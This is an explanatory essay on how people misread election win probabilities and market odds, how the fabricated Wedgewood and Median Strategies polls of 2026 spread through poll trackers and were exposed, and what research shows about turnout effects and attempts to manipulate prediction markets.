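In the rain study, Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella for an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among people who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it meant how much of the time it would rain, and 51% among those who thought it meant how much of the area would get rain. People can misunderstand a probability and still make nearly the same decision, at least when a higher number means more rain under every reading. It is less clear that this would hold for elections, where someone who mistook a 76% chance of winning for a vote share would expect one of the biggest landslides on record.

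### Rounding to yes or no

Nathaniel Rakich told CJR that people round a 70% chance up to 100%. This is a different mistake, since people who make it know that the number is a chance. Similarly, the journalist David Leonhardt, quoted by Pew Research Center, said that people understand a die will sometimes land on 1 if they roll it 100 times, but when they see a probability for one event they ask, "Is this going to happen or not?"

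These are the impressions of experienced people, but experiments that ask readers for a number find the opposite of rounding up. In the Pew panel, people who had just read that candidate A had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at 69.9% on average. The average may hide a minority who answered 100%, but most people clearly moved towards 50%. Some were probably confusing the chance with the vote share. Others may have had good reason to lower the number, since forecasters gave Clinton very high chances in 2016 and she lost.

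Another experiment by Urminsky and colleagues, on betting, supports the same conclusion. They let 418 people bet up to $5 on a basketball game, and a few would receive their winnings. A dollar on the winning team would pay $3, so anyone certain of the result should have bet the full $5 on the favourite. In a game with a 91% favourite, people who saw the probability bet on average only $2.39 more on the favourite than on the underdog, compared with $1.62 more among people who saw the predicted 14-point spread. According to Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them*, people bet more when they saw chances, whether or not they knew basketball well.

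The best evidence that people round probabilities comes from research on reasoning in general. Johnson, Merchant and Keil's *Belief digitization* reports eight studies in which people treated uncertain information as simply true or false when drawing further conclusions from it. Suppose an election forecast gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, and a tax bill has a 50% chance of passing if she wins and a 10% chance if she loses. The bill's overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, but a reader who takes her win as given will say 50%.

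Such a reader might well answer "70%" if a researcher asked about the candidate's chance, and still plan as if the candidate had already won. So Rakich could be right about how people use a forecast even though the surveys show them reporting lower chances than they read. The idea is plausible but poorly supported, because nobody seems to have tested it directly with election forecasts.

Journalists can also round a probability to a yes or no before it reaches the public. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when forecasters in Italy supply percentages, journalists report only that it will rain or that it won't. Headline writers do the same when they call a candidate with a 90% chance a "lock".

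### Blaming the forecaster

After an upset, people often say the forecast was wrong. One miss justifies trusting a forecaster slightly less, but it is a mistake to trust them much less or to judge them by something other than the probability they gave.

In a two-man race, "Lula has a 40% chance" and "Bolsonaro has a 60% chance" are the same forecast. But *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* found, across seven experiments, that once people know the outcome, they give more credit to the version that names what happened. This held even for people who saw both versions and agreed that they were logically equivalent, and even when the forecast that named the right outcome was the less accurate one. If Lula wins, for instance, a forecaster who said "Bolsonaro has a 30% chance" did better than one who said "Lula has a 60% chance", but may get less credit.

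Headline writers have some influence over a forecaster's reputation because they choose which candidate's odds to report. Before the Brazilian runoff, the Rio Times reported that bettors backed Bolsonaro at 83%. If it had written that they gave Lula a 17% chance, the same odds might have attracted less ridicule afterwards.

The size of a probability affects how much people trust the forecaster before anyone knows the result. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) quotes the summary of a study by Bagchi and Ince, who found that people regard a forecaster who gives a team a 70% chance as more confident, thorough and trustworthy than one who gives it a 30% chance, and judge the 70% forecast to be more accurate. Since a 70% chance for one team is a 30% chance for the other, these judgements can't be about the quality of the forecast. Forecasters and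 newsrooms can therefore gain trust by leading with the favourite, though that framing also looks worst after an upset.

Whether a forecaster uses words or numbers affects credibility less than one might expect. The experiments in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* found no difference between the two before the outcome was known. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when forecasters had called an event unlikely, those who used numbers kept more credibility if it happened, and those who used words kept more if it didn't. For events called likely, the format made no difference, so a newsroom that quotes an 83% favourite can't expect the precise number to protect its credibility much if the favourite loses.

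When a result differs from the odds, people who trust the odds may blame the election. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) describes a survey for a network of American election officials, in which more than a third of likely voters said that a result out of line with prediction-market odds would make them trust the election less. The question was hypothetical, and people may react less strongly in practice. But something similar had already happened after the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June. Traders had expected Spencer Pratt to reach the runoff, and paid influencers spread rumours that the gap between the odds and the count was evidence of rigging.

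### Do the findings apply to market odds?

No experiment on how people read probabilities seems to have used market odds. The experiments described here used real or invented statistical forecasts, and the survey that asked about prediction markets wasn't an experiment. So researchers know less about how people read market odds, which CNN now runs along the bottom of its screen, than about how they read statistical forecasts.

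The main confusion about model forecasts probably extends to market odds. A price of 76 cents reported as "76%" looks exactly like a model's win probability, and readers who picture a landslide when a model gives a candidate a 75% chance have no obvious reason to interpret a market's 75% differently. The marble and basketball experiments suggest that the error isn't specific to polls or politics.

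Some readers may discount market odds because they come from gamblers, while others may trust them more because real money is involved. Odds also move all day, and a viewer who watches them go from 60% to 70% may react more to the increase than to the probability itself.

How networks show the odds may matter more than either. In the Pew panel, people were about four times as likely to mistake a chance of winning for a vote share when they saw only the chance as when they saw both. A ticker of Kalshi prices shows only the chance, while CBS puts Kalshi's odds beside its own polls, which is closer to the format that confused the fewest people. But in the experiments both numbers came from the same forecast and agreed. A poll and a market can disagree, and a viewer who sees a tied poll next to odds of 70% has to work out whether one is wrong or whether they measure different things.

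## How does one error reach many sources?

A poll goes into polling averages, the averages go into election models, traders watch all of these, and commentators quote whichever number is handy. A reader may therefore meet the same poll four or five times in different forms. If the poll is wrong, the numbers built on it will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Because these numbers still agree with each other, readers have less reason to question them than they would if a poll and a market disagreed.

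### Wedgewood's invented polls

In 2026 an anonymous group calling itself Wedgewood Polls sent made-up polls through most of this chain. It appeared in June and published surveys of some of the year's most closely watched races. On 20 October it admitted on X that nearly all of its data was invented. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that the group called this an "experimental project" to test how easily a fake firm could be taken seriously. The group said that one crowdfunded poll, in Nebraska, was real.

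Before listing Wedgewood's polls, The New York Times had asked who the pollsters were, how they drew and weighted their samples, and who paid for the work. Wedgewood answered every question. FiftyPlusOne, the polling site that G. Elliott Morris founded with other former FiveThirtyEight staff, asked similar questions. Wedgewood gave it two names, and the site confirmed that one of them had worked in polling. Both checks relied heavily on information that Wedgewood chose to provide.

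RealClearPolitics kept Wedgewood out because the firm had no track record, staff directory or social media history, and its website looked like a placeholder (Clement, 2026, *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*). These simpler checks worked better than a questionnaire, but they would also keep out honest newcomers for a while.

Once Wedgewood was in the Times database, others could use its polls without checking them again. Nate Silver said his model generally took its midterm polls from the Times and didn't usually screen them again, according to EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026). *The Polling Pretenders* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that Wedgewood's numbers also entered the averages of aggregators used by CBS News, NewsNation and The Hill, and stayed there for about four months. Newsweek, Breitbart, The Daily Beast and the Washington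 Examiner also published the polls.

A cruder fake two months earlier, in August, had spread less widely. A 21-year-old using the name Median Strategies released invented polls of the Los Angeles mayor's race and of elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. According to PBS News, the Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne left them out, and the Times and FiftyPlusOne noted that the polls lacked basic information such as who ran the firm. Several news organisations reported the polls anyway, and Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass shared the one that showed her ahead.

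Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi told NPR its markets had "barely reacted" to the Median polls and called election markets a filter for misinformation. Traders may have recognized the polls as fake, but the polls never entered the main averages, so the small reaction is weak evidence of how traders would treat a fake poll that did.

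Polling fraud is older than either case. Morris recalls that the firm Research 2000 faked an approval tracker for the website Daily Kos for over a year before anyone caught it. Morris argues that AI tools now make convincing paperwork and detailed tables very easy to produce.

### How FiftyPlusOne caught the fake

Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) began the investigation in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* after a tip that, unlike earlier ones, came with evidence. They asked Wedgewood for the raw file of its latest poll, on the Mississippi Senate race. Wedgewood sent the file and said it had interviewed people from 12 to 14 October through Pollfish, a platform that recruits respondents online.

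The poll already looked odd, with the Republican senator, Cindy Hyde-Smith, only four points ahead. It came out hours after Sabato's Crystal Ball, a well-known ratings site, had moved the race from "Safe" to "Likely" Republican, so a reader who saw both would have thought the poll confirmed the new rating.

The data was also suspiciously tidy. Before weighting, 67% of respondents were white and 31% Black, not far from the state's rough split of 60 to 37. The design effect, which measures how much weighting reduces a sample's effective size, was only 1.18, so the 511 respondents were equivalent to about 433. At 2.4, the design effect of a large academic survey of 2024 voters, they would have been equivalent to about 213.

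Tidy data doesn't prove that a poll is fake, so FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 real interviews in Mississippi to use as a comparison. It ignored what the interviews showed about the race. Two columns that pollsters rarely look at showed that the suspect file was fake.

Pollfish gives each respondent a numeric identifier. In the genuine file, these identifiers had nine or ten digits, and about half began with a hyphen. In Wedgewood's file, all 511 had nine digits and none had a hyphen. If each identifier has an even chance of a hyphen, the chance of finding none in 511 is 1 in 2⁵¹¹, or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴.

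The interview identifier appears to be a running count of every interview the platform has conducted, now in the billions. In a genuine file it rises almost perfectly in step with submission time, but in Wedgewood's file the two were unrelated.

The tiny probability holds only if Pollfish hadn't changed its number format that week and no software had stripped out the hyphens. Either could have made a real survey produce the same pattern. To check, FiftyPlusOne asked Pollfish how the columns should behave and looked at a file from another pollster who used the platform. The scrambled interview numbers helped too, because a lost hyphen couldn't explain them.

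FiftyPlusOne sent its questions on 20 October and gave Wedgewood until midnight. Wedgewood published its confession instead.

### What the trackers removed

The Times, FiftyPlusOne, Silver Bulletin and Decision Desk HQ all deleted the polls. Axios had counted 15 on the Times tracker, and Decision Desk HQ removed 17 from its own lists. Outlets also added editor's notes to old articles, according to Hallelujah 95.5's *Second Polling Firm Admits To Fabricating Data* (2026), so those stories stayed up with a warning. Earlier screenshots don't include the notes, and readers may still believe what the polls led them to think about a race.

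The corrections contained errors of their own. The Hallelujah 95.5 article, which is tagged "ai-assisted", calls Median Strategies "Media Strategies". Greenwood wrote that the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow was running for governor, when she was running for the Senate.

The most serious harm anyone has attributed to Wedgewood is the damage to McMorrow's campaign. In late June, Wedgewood published a poll that put her in single digits in the Democratic primary. She said her fundraising then "dried up" and reporters began calling to ask whether she would quit. She suspended her campaign on 5 July, a month before the election (FOX 17, *Democrat Mallory McMorrow suspends her Michigan Senate campaign*, 2026).

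Her account of the reporters' calls is direct evidence that the fake poll reached reporters and changed what they asked. It is much less clear whether the poll ended her campaign. Raw Story's *Ex-Senate hopeful erupts after pollster admits faking data* (2026) notes that Wedgewood was one of several firms that had her trailing by a wide margin, so donors might have left without its poll. A caption on Roth Smith's (2026) *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* nevertheless states that an opponent of the eventual nominee "pulled out due to polling conducted by Wedgewood." Comparing daily donation records with the release dates of each firm's polls could test that claim.

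FiftyPlusOne now plans to meet new pollsters in person or by video and may examine their raw data. Anonymous pollsters remain a wider problem. Clement found that pollsters that named no staff on their websites, including Wedgewood, had produced 14% of the Times tracker's polls on the national vote for Congress and competitive Senate races. One of them, SoCal Strategies, took down its website and accounts the morning after Clement wrote to it.

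### One invented poll in an average of five

Suppose four real polls show a candidate ahead by 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, an average lead of 2. Someone then publishes an invented poll showing a lead of 12.

| | Leads in the average | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real polls only | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| With the invented poll | 1, 2, 2, 3, 12 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose four real polls each show a candidate ahead by 2 points, and a fake poll shows the same candidate ahead by 12. Including the fake doubles the average lead to 4 points. A fake poll moves a simple average by the gap between it and the average of the real polls, divided by the total number of polls, which here is (12 − 2) / 5, or 2 points. With 19 real polls, the same fake would move the average by only half a point. The median would stay at 2 points, though several fakes in the same race could shift it too.

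The candidate's expected share rises only from 51% to 52%, but if an average of five polls typically misses that share by about 2.4 points, the chance of winning rises from about 66% to about 80%.

A fake poll showing a lead of 4 points rather than 12 moves the average by less than half a point and is much harder to spot. One that copies the current average doesn't change it, but makes five surveys appear to support the number when only four do.

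Silver tested how much Wedgewood's polls had affected his model by rerunning it without them. The averages and forecasts were basically unchanged, probably because the big general-election races had many other polls. This is the best kind of evidence available in this case because it compares the same forecast with and without the error. The test doesn't cover primaries, where polls are scarcer and one fake poll can make up a fifth of an average.

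### Counting one poll three times

A reader can enlarge the error again by counting sources that share it as separate evidence. Suppose she has no idea who will win, so she starts at even odds. She then sees a polling average, an election model and a market price, each of which would by itself justify giving one candidate an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1.

If the three sources are independent, she should multiply 4 × 4 × 4 to get odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%, and expect to be wrong once in 65 times. If all three rest on one poll, the second and third add no evidence, so she should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, and expect to be wrong once in five times. If the poll turns out to be invented, she should go back to 50%, because none of the three sources is then evidence.

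The average of five polls shows both steps together. The real polls justified a probability of 66%, and the invented one raised it to 80%. A model and a market that followed the average would also be near 80%. A reader who took all three as separate confirmation would end up at about 98%. Counting the same evidence three times adds more error than the invented poll does.

Real sources usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a poll justifies odds of 4 to 1. A model combines that poll with past election results, which add a factor of 1.5, so it gives 6 to 1, or 86%. Traders see the model and pick up clues about early voting, which add a factor of 1.2, so the price settles at 7.2 to 1, or 88%. The reader should then believe 88%, since the price already includes the evidence from the poll and the model. Multiplying the three published odds would give about 173 to 1, or over 99%.

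In practice, readers aren't given these factors. Research on market prices suggests that traders often add little information of their own, but the amount varies by race and by date. A reader who doesn't know how much the sources overlap is safest relying on the best-informed one and treating the others as mostly repetition, although this loses some real information when the sources are partly independent.

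### Election night 2018

An honest mistake can spread the same way, and much faster. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast for the US House elections of 6 November 2018 gave the Democrats about a seven-in-eight chance of winning the House. The site also ran a live model that updated the forecast as officials published results.

The live model gave too much weight to partial vote counts. Many of the early counts favoured Republicans, partly because places report at different times and not in a representative order, so for a while the model made Republicans favourites to keep the House. Silver wrote on the site that the live forecast was "too aggressive", and his team changed it to wait for news organisations to call races. In the end, the Democrats gained about 40 seats.

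While the forecast was swinging, the price of a bet on a Republican House jumped on PredictIt, and yields on US government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The rise in yields makes sense if traders believed the forecast, because many investors expected a Republican House to bring more tax cuts and borrowing.

But the timing is equally consistent with traders seeing the model's early counts on television and state websites and misreading them in the same way, without ever looking at FiveThirtyEight. Some disappointing results for Democrats that evening, particularly in Florida, were real. Bond traders might also have followed PredictIt, or PredictIt traders might have followed bonds.

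The repair offers a partial test of whether traders were following the model. When Silver's team changed the model's settings, the forecast moved although the votes had not. If a market price reversed in the same minute, with no new results, that would be strong evidence that traders were following the model. But results were arriving all the time, so it is hard to find a minute without any.

The case that a faulty model moved prices is stronger for PredictIt than for the bond market. PredictIt had low betting limits and attracted people who follow election forecasts closely. Traders exchange hundreds of billions of dollars of US government bonds a day, although far less in the American evening, and they have many reasons to buy and sell. The evidence that the model moved the bond market is therefore mostly that the market moved soon after the model's error.

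### Do people notice when sources overlap?

Correlation neglect is economists' term for the mistake of counting overlapping sources as separate evidence. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). They paid participants to estimate an unknown number from four computers' hints. One group saw all four hints directly. The other group saw computer A's hint directly but received the other three through intermediaries, each reporting the average of A's hint and one of the other hints.

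Suppose A's hint is 50 and the other three hints are 10. The right estimate is the average of all four, 20. The second group sees A's 50 and three reports of 30, because each intermediary has averaged A's number with their own hint. Averaging these four reports gives 35, because A's number has influenced all of them. A careful participant can correct for this by working out that an intermediary who saw A's 50 and reported 30 must have had a hint of 10.

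Many participants didn't undo it, and their estimates leaned too far towards computer A, while others handled the problem correctly. Most of those who failed could do the arithmetic but hadn't noticed that anything needed correcting. When the researchers drew their attention to the underlying hints, the estimates improved a great deal. An election poll that feeds an average, a model and a market plays the same role as computer A, except that readers usually can't work backwards to the hidden hints.

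In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had people read several news-like reports that supported the same conclusion. For some readers the reports drew on different original sources, and for others they all drew on one. Both groups were about equally confident in the conclusion. This held even for people who had just said that several independent sources would be more convincing than one.

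Later experiments by Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) suggest that people can tell independent agreement from repetition if they are shown where the claims come from. The researchers argued that readers in earlier experiments had been unsure whether the "different" sources were really independent. When the materials made that clear, people gave more weight to true agreement than to repetition. Forecast coverage rarely shows where its claims come from. None of these experiments used election odds, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

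### Why sensible people copy each other

Trackers and newsrooms also copy, often for good reasons. The theory of information cascades explains how copying can spread errors even when everyone reasons correctly. Abhijit Banerjee published one version in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year.

Suppose people take turns guessing whether the answer is A or B. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, and each hears the earlier guesses but not the clues behind them. The first two people say A. The third has a clue for B, but she infers that the first two had clues for A. Two clues against one make A twice as likely as B, so she says A too. She would have said A whatever her clue was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her guess. Everyone after her is in the same position, so they all say A, even if the answer is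 B.

A hundred people may now be saying A, but the evidence behind them is still only two clues, which together give 4 to 1 odds, or an 80% chance, that A is right. If people whose evidence is evenly balanced go with their own clue, the crowd settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If the same hundred people had written down their clues in secret, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

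In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had participants play this game by drawing coloured balls from a hidden urn. Cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some led participants to choose the wrong urn. In longer games, Jacob Goeree and colleagues found in 2007 that cascades kept breaking and forming again because people sometimes trusted their own clue over the earlier guesses. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that people follow others too little. On average, they abandoned their own clue only when the odds against it exceeded about 2 to 1.

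That seems to contradict research on correlation neglect, the tendency to give repeated information too much weight. The difference may be that each player in these games has private information. Someone reading about a Senate race in another state usually has none to weigh against the crowd's view.

The Wedgewood case only partly fits the theory. Silver's model took the Times list as given, so it behaved like the third player. The Times and FiftyPlusOne each did their own vetting, but both got their answers from Wedgewood, so they made the same error without either copying the other.

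The theory also predicts that cascades are fragile, since so little evidence supports them. That fits this case, where one public investigation was enough to make the main trackers drop Wedgewood within days. The check came late, though, partly because of its cost. LoGiurato reports that the $900 price made Morris hesitate, because FiftyPlusOne is a small operation. When one tracker pays for a test survey, all the others benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

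## Do quoted odds change what people do, and can they be moved on purpose?

Voters, donors and officials see election forecasts before they act, and some may act differently as a result. An error in a forecast could therefore change who wins as well as mislead people. That possibility also gives partisans a reason to push the odds in their favour.

### Do lopsided odds keep voters at home?

Political scientists often describe the decision to vote with a formula that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968. A person votes if

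P × B + D > C,

where P is the chance that this one vote decides the election, B is what the person gains if their side wins, D is the value they place on doing their civic duty, and C is the cost in time and trouble. A forecast that makes the race look settled lowers the voter's idea of P.

Westwood and colleagues used a game to test whether quoted odds change what people do. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and had them play five rounds, randomly assigning each person to one of two teams each round. Voting cost $1. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning. They believed these came from a poll of the players, but the researchers drew both at random.

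Players voted less as their team's chance of winning moved away from 50%. Turnout was 3.4 points lower for teams with a 70% chance than for teams at even odds, and 6.9 points lower for teams with a 90% chance. The effect was similar for teams that were behind. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

The contrast between probabilities and vote shares is less sharp than it looks. Voting fell by an estimated 0.17 points for each point of probability and 0.13 for each point of vote share, though the second estimate is very imprecise because the vote shares only ran from 40% to 60%. The format still matters because the same lead is a much bigger number as a probability. At those rates, a projected 55% of the vote would lower turnout by about 0.7 points, and an 87% chance of winning by about 6.

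Players also weren't calculating P. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of being decisive. That is almost never true in a large group, yet many people voted, and it made no difference whether they were told the group had 32 or 512 members. They seem to have roughly judged whether the race was still open, and real voters probably do the same.

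In the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters in real elections, people from 1952 to 2016 who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race, even after adjusting for past voting, party and the actual margin. This is a correlation, and people who care little about an election may both assume it is settled and skip it.

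In 2016, more than 30% of Democrats expected Hillary Clinton to win comfortably. If forecasts had caused all of that confidence, and it had made those people 2.5% less likely to vote, Clinton would have lost about 0.75% of Democratic votes, or less than half a percent of all votes. That would have been more than her 0.2-point margin of defeat in Michigan but less than her margins in Pennsylvania (0.7) and Wisconsin (0.8), and winning Michigan alone would not have made her president.

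Andrew Gelman agreed with Westwood and colleagues that win probabilities give people the wrong idea of a race, but he was sceptical about their effect on turnout. Many things influence whether people vote, and he had seen too many claims that a small nudge changes behaviour a lot. He didn't rule out an effect, since small differences can decide a close election, and concluded that he didn't know.

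Oleg Urminsky, whose experiments found that people misread win probabilities, was more doubtful. Across four of his team's studies, with 854 participants, the format of the forecast had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. He also pointed out that people misread the odds by a large margin only in lopsided races, where a great many people would have to stay home to change the result.

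Solomon Messing, one of the researchers behind the game, replied that asking people about their intentions can't settle the question, because they can say yes without having to do anything. In the team's survey experiment, 93% said they would vote whichever forecast they saw. The game made voting costly, and the effect appeared. This is a good reason to discount the surveys, but it doesn't show how big the effect is in a real election. Players had no loyalty to a team they had joined a minute earlier, so the game left out most of D.

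Exit polls provide better evidence about real voters. People in some French overseas territories used to vote after broadcasters had released exit polls from the mainland, which lowered turnout there by about 12 percentage points. But an exit poll comes close to announcing the winner, so a forecast published weeks ahead should have a much smaller effect. In field experiments in the United States, telephone calls telling people a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but postcards with the same message did not.

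### Bandwagons, donors and officials

A forecast could also change whom people support. The French study found that people who still voted after the exit polls were more likely to choose the expected winner. The evidence for this bandwagon effect from ordinary polls and forecasts is mixed. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a working paper on prediction markets, concludes from earlier research that direct effects on voters are the exception, and that politicians, donors and journalists react much more. That is plausible, since a donor who backs a hopeless candidate wastes money and so loses much more than a voter who does the same.

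Officials may react to quoted odds too. Westwood and colleagues point to reports that the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference in 2016 partly because it was confident that Clinton would win. James Comey, then FBI director, later linked his certainty that she would win to his decision to tell Congress about the reopened investigation into her emails. If his letter cost her votes, the general confidence that she would win helped make her victory less likely. But polls and commentators had also encouraged that confidence, so nobody can say how much of it came from probability forecasts.

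Nechepurenko argues that prices influence people because everyone knows that others can see them. Suppose ten large donors each privately think their candidate should withdraw, but none wants to be the first to say so. They may all stay quiet if they talk only to their own advisers. But if a television network shows a 50% chance of withdrawal, and each donor knows the other nine have seen it, the first phone call becomes much easier to make. The donors have learned little about the candidate from the price, but they now know that doubts like theirs are public.

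Nechepurenko's example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket's odds that he would drop out reportedly rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June to 33% during it and about 50% the next day. Biden withdrew on 21 July. Donors and party leaders had watched the same debate, however, and were also reading polls, editorials and each other's comments. *Price as Focal Point* doesn't claim that the market caused the panic, and leaves the size of any effect open.

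The paper also plays down the episode because the price of a Trump victory jumped 11 points after the debate but was only 2 points above its starting point four hours later. This mixes up two contracts. A debate can make a new Democratic nominee far more likely while leaving Trump's chances almost unchanged, so the brief jump in the Trump price is weak evidence about how much the price of a new nominee influenced people.

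Politicians paid the most attention to Polymarket's presidential market that summer, when fairly small orders could still move its prices a long way. By October the market had far more money in it and was harder to move.

### When a forecast makes itself true or false

Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 51% of the vote, with a typical error of 2 points. The candidate's chance of winning is then Φ(1/2), or 69%. Now suppose publishing a forecast changes the vote. If her supporters relax when she looks safe, she might lose half a point of the vote for every 10 points the published chance is above 50%. If undecided voters like to back a winner, she might gain half a point instead.

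| Response to the forecast | Her real chance after the forecaster publishes 69% | The forecast that would be accurate once published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% |
| Supporters relax | 51% | 60% |
| Voters join the favourite | 84% | 95% |

If supporters relax, a 60% forecast lowers the candidate's expected vote share by half a point to 50.5%, which makes her real chance of winning 60%. A forecaster who published 69%, the correct figure before any forecast came out, would look overconfident.

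If voters join the favourite, a quoted 95% chance of winning is accurate only because people have seen it. A market that settled at that figure would still be well calibrated, since 95% of such favourites would win. Calibration checks therefore can't show whether a forecaster only predicted an outcome or also helped cause it.

The half-point response is a made-up figure to illustrate the arithmetic, and there is no research evidence of an effect that large. There is also reason to expect a smaller one, because players on the leading and trailing teams in the voting game responded alike. If voters do the same in an election, both candidates lose votes and their shares barely change. A forecast shifts the result only if one side's supporters see it more or react to it more. Westwood and colleagues argue that this happened in 2016, because liberal audiences saw more forecasts.

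### Can a trader push the odds?

Levy (2026) reports in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* that analysts worry wealthy partisans who don't mind losing money could bid up their candidate's odds to influence public opinion. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, answered that in a busy market the price "will snap back" and the manipulator will lose.

If a contract is worth 50 cents and someone pushes it to 60, the price should snap back, because other traders can bet against it and expect to make 10 cents on each contract. But they have to be fairly sure that it is worth 50 cents. If they suspect that the buyer knows something they don't, they will leave the price alone or even buy too.

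The best test so far is an experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi report in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). They chose 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people traded play money that they could turn into donations to charity. The markets covered subjects such as the 2024 election, the war in Ukraine and AI, and most had a couple of dozen traders. In each market, they randomly either bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 points, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points, or did nothing. They then tracked the prices.

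| Time after the trades | Gap between the "yes" and "no" markets | Share of the push that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

When trades with no information behind them moved market prices, over half of the change remained two months later. Other traders corrected the prices fastest in the first week and more slowly after that.

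Pushes faded faster in markets with more traders. After a week, traders had reversed 33% of the push in markets above the median and 17% in the rest. They had reversed 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere, although this difference was only marginally significant. Traders who can check a price against another estimate are presumably less likely to assume that a stranger's bet reflects new information.

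These markets were small and very cheap to move. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than $2 worth of play money to push. They repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that paid out in real money, pushing each by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Traders again reversed part of the push, but the markets pushed toward "yes" stayed above those pushed toward "no" throughout the week or so of tracking.

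The result can't be applied to a presidential race with hundreds of millions of dollars bet on it, but it applies better to much of what the exchanges now list. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), found that 460 of the 470 congressional seats on the 2026 ballot had a market. ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found that contests in four places accounted for 67% of state-level betting, while most other markets hardly traded. Many House districts also have few public polls, so traders there have little to check a price against.

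Kalshi also says that its odds recover quickly from large bets. According to the company's account, reported by Michigan Public, a trader put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in a market on the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and moved the odds for only nine seconds. This shows that the market could absorb a large order, but it is one case, chosen by the exchange, and it doesn't show that the price was right. Just before the primary, Kalshi's market put Pratt's chance of reaching the runoff at 82%, although the largest polls of likely voters had him third. He finished third.

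### What laboratories and models add

Economists have also paid people to manipulate small markets in the laboratory. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported in 2006 that giving some traders a bonus for higher prices didn't make prices less accurate. The other traders guessed that some were pushing prices up and became more willing to sell. In 2009 Hanson and Oprea published a mathematical model in which a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Better-informed traders can profit from the manipulator's bad bets, which gives traders a reason to gather more information.

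This argument depends on the other traders knowing that manipulators are present and being able to find out more. Both conditions are more likely to hold in a Senate race with many polls than in an obscure primary. A later laboratory study was also less reassuring. In 2013 Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter found that determined manipulators with enough money could ruin a market's prices and mislead people who used them to make forecasts.

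*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one very rich trader who had a biased view. The trader shifted the price for a while, by an amount that depended on their share of the money and on how wrong they were. Suppose the price is the money-weighted average of traders' views, a trader with 20% of the money thinks a candidate has a 90% chance, and everyone else thinks 50%. The price will be 58%, because the trader raises it by 20% of the 40-point difference. In the simulation, the shift lasted longer when the other traders copied the price or changed their minds slowly.

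The simulation probably makes recovery look too easy. In each period, every simulated trader received new, slightly inaccurate information about the true state of the election, so the price kept moving back toward the correct value. Real traders get polls, which may share an error, and they may go weeks without a new one. Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits on how much one person can bet, particularly on elections.

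### The large bets of 2024

In 2024, a French national bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump through Polymarket. Smart and colleagues put the bet at $45 million and say it temporarily raised Trump's odds. Many people suspected the trader was trying to make Trump look like the winner.

The available evidence suggests that the trader wasn't trying to manipulate the odds. The trader, who called himself Théo, told the Wall Street Journal that he had no political aim and wanted to make money. He said he had paid for surveys asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote, because he thought some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their own preference. Polymarket said its inquiry had found no sign of manipulation.

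Both had an interest in saying so, but his trading fits the explanation. He reportedly built up the position in small purchases across several accounts, which kept the price from jumping, while a manipulator would want a jump. He also won. If his account is true, he was the kind of well-informed trader that defenders of these markets hope to attract. But a viewer who saw the odds that October couldn't have known this, and an honest but mistaken trader moves a price just as far as a manipulator does.

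In an October 2024 report cited by Cutting and colleagues, Fortune described research that found Polymarket was full of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves. Chaos Labs, one of the firms that did the research, estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the presidential market. Wash trades don't necessarily change the price, since the same person is buying and selling, but they inflate the trading volume, which a careful reader would use to judge how seriously to take the price.

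### Betting on what you can control

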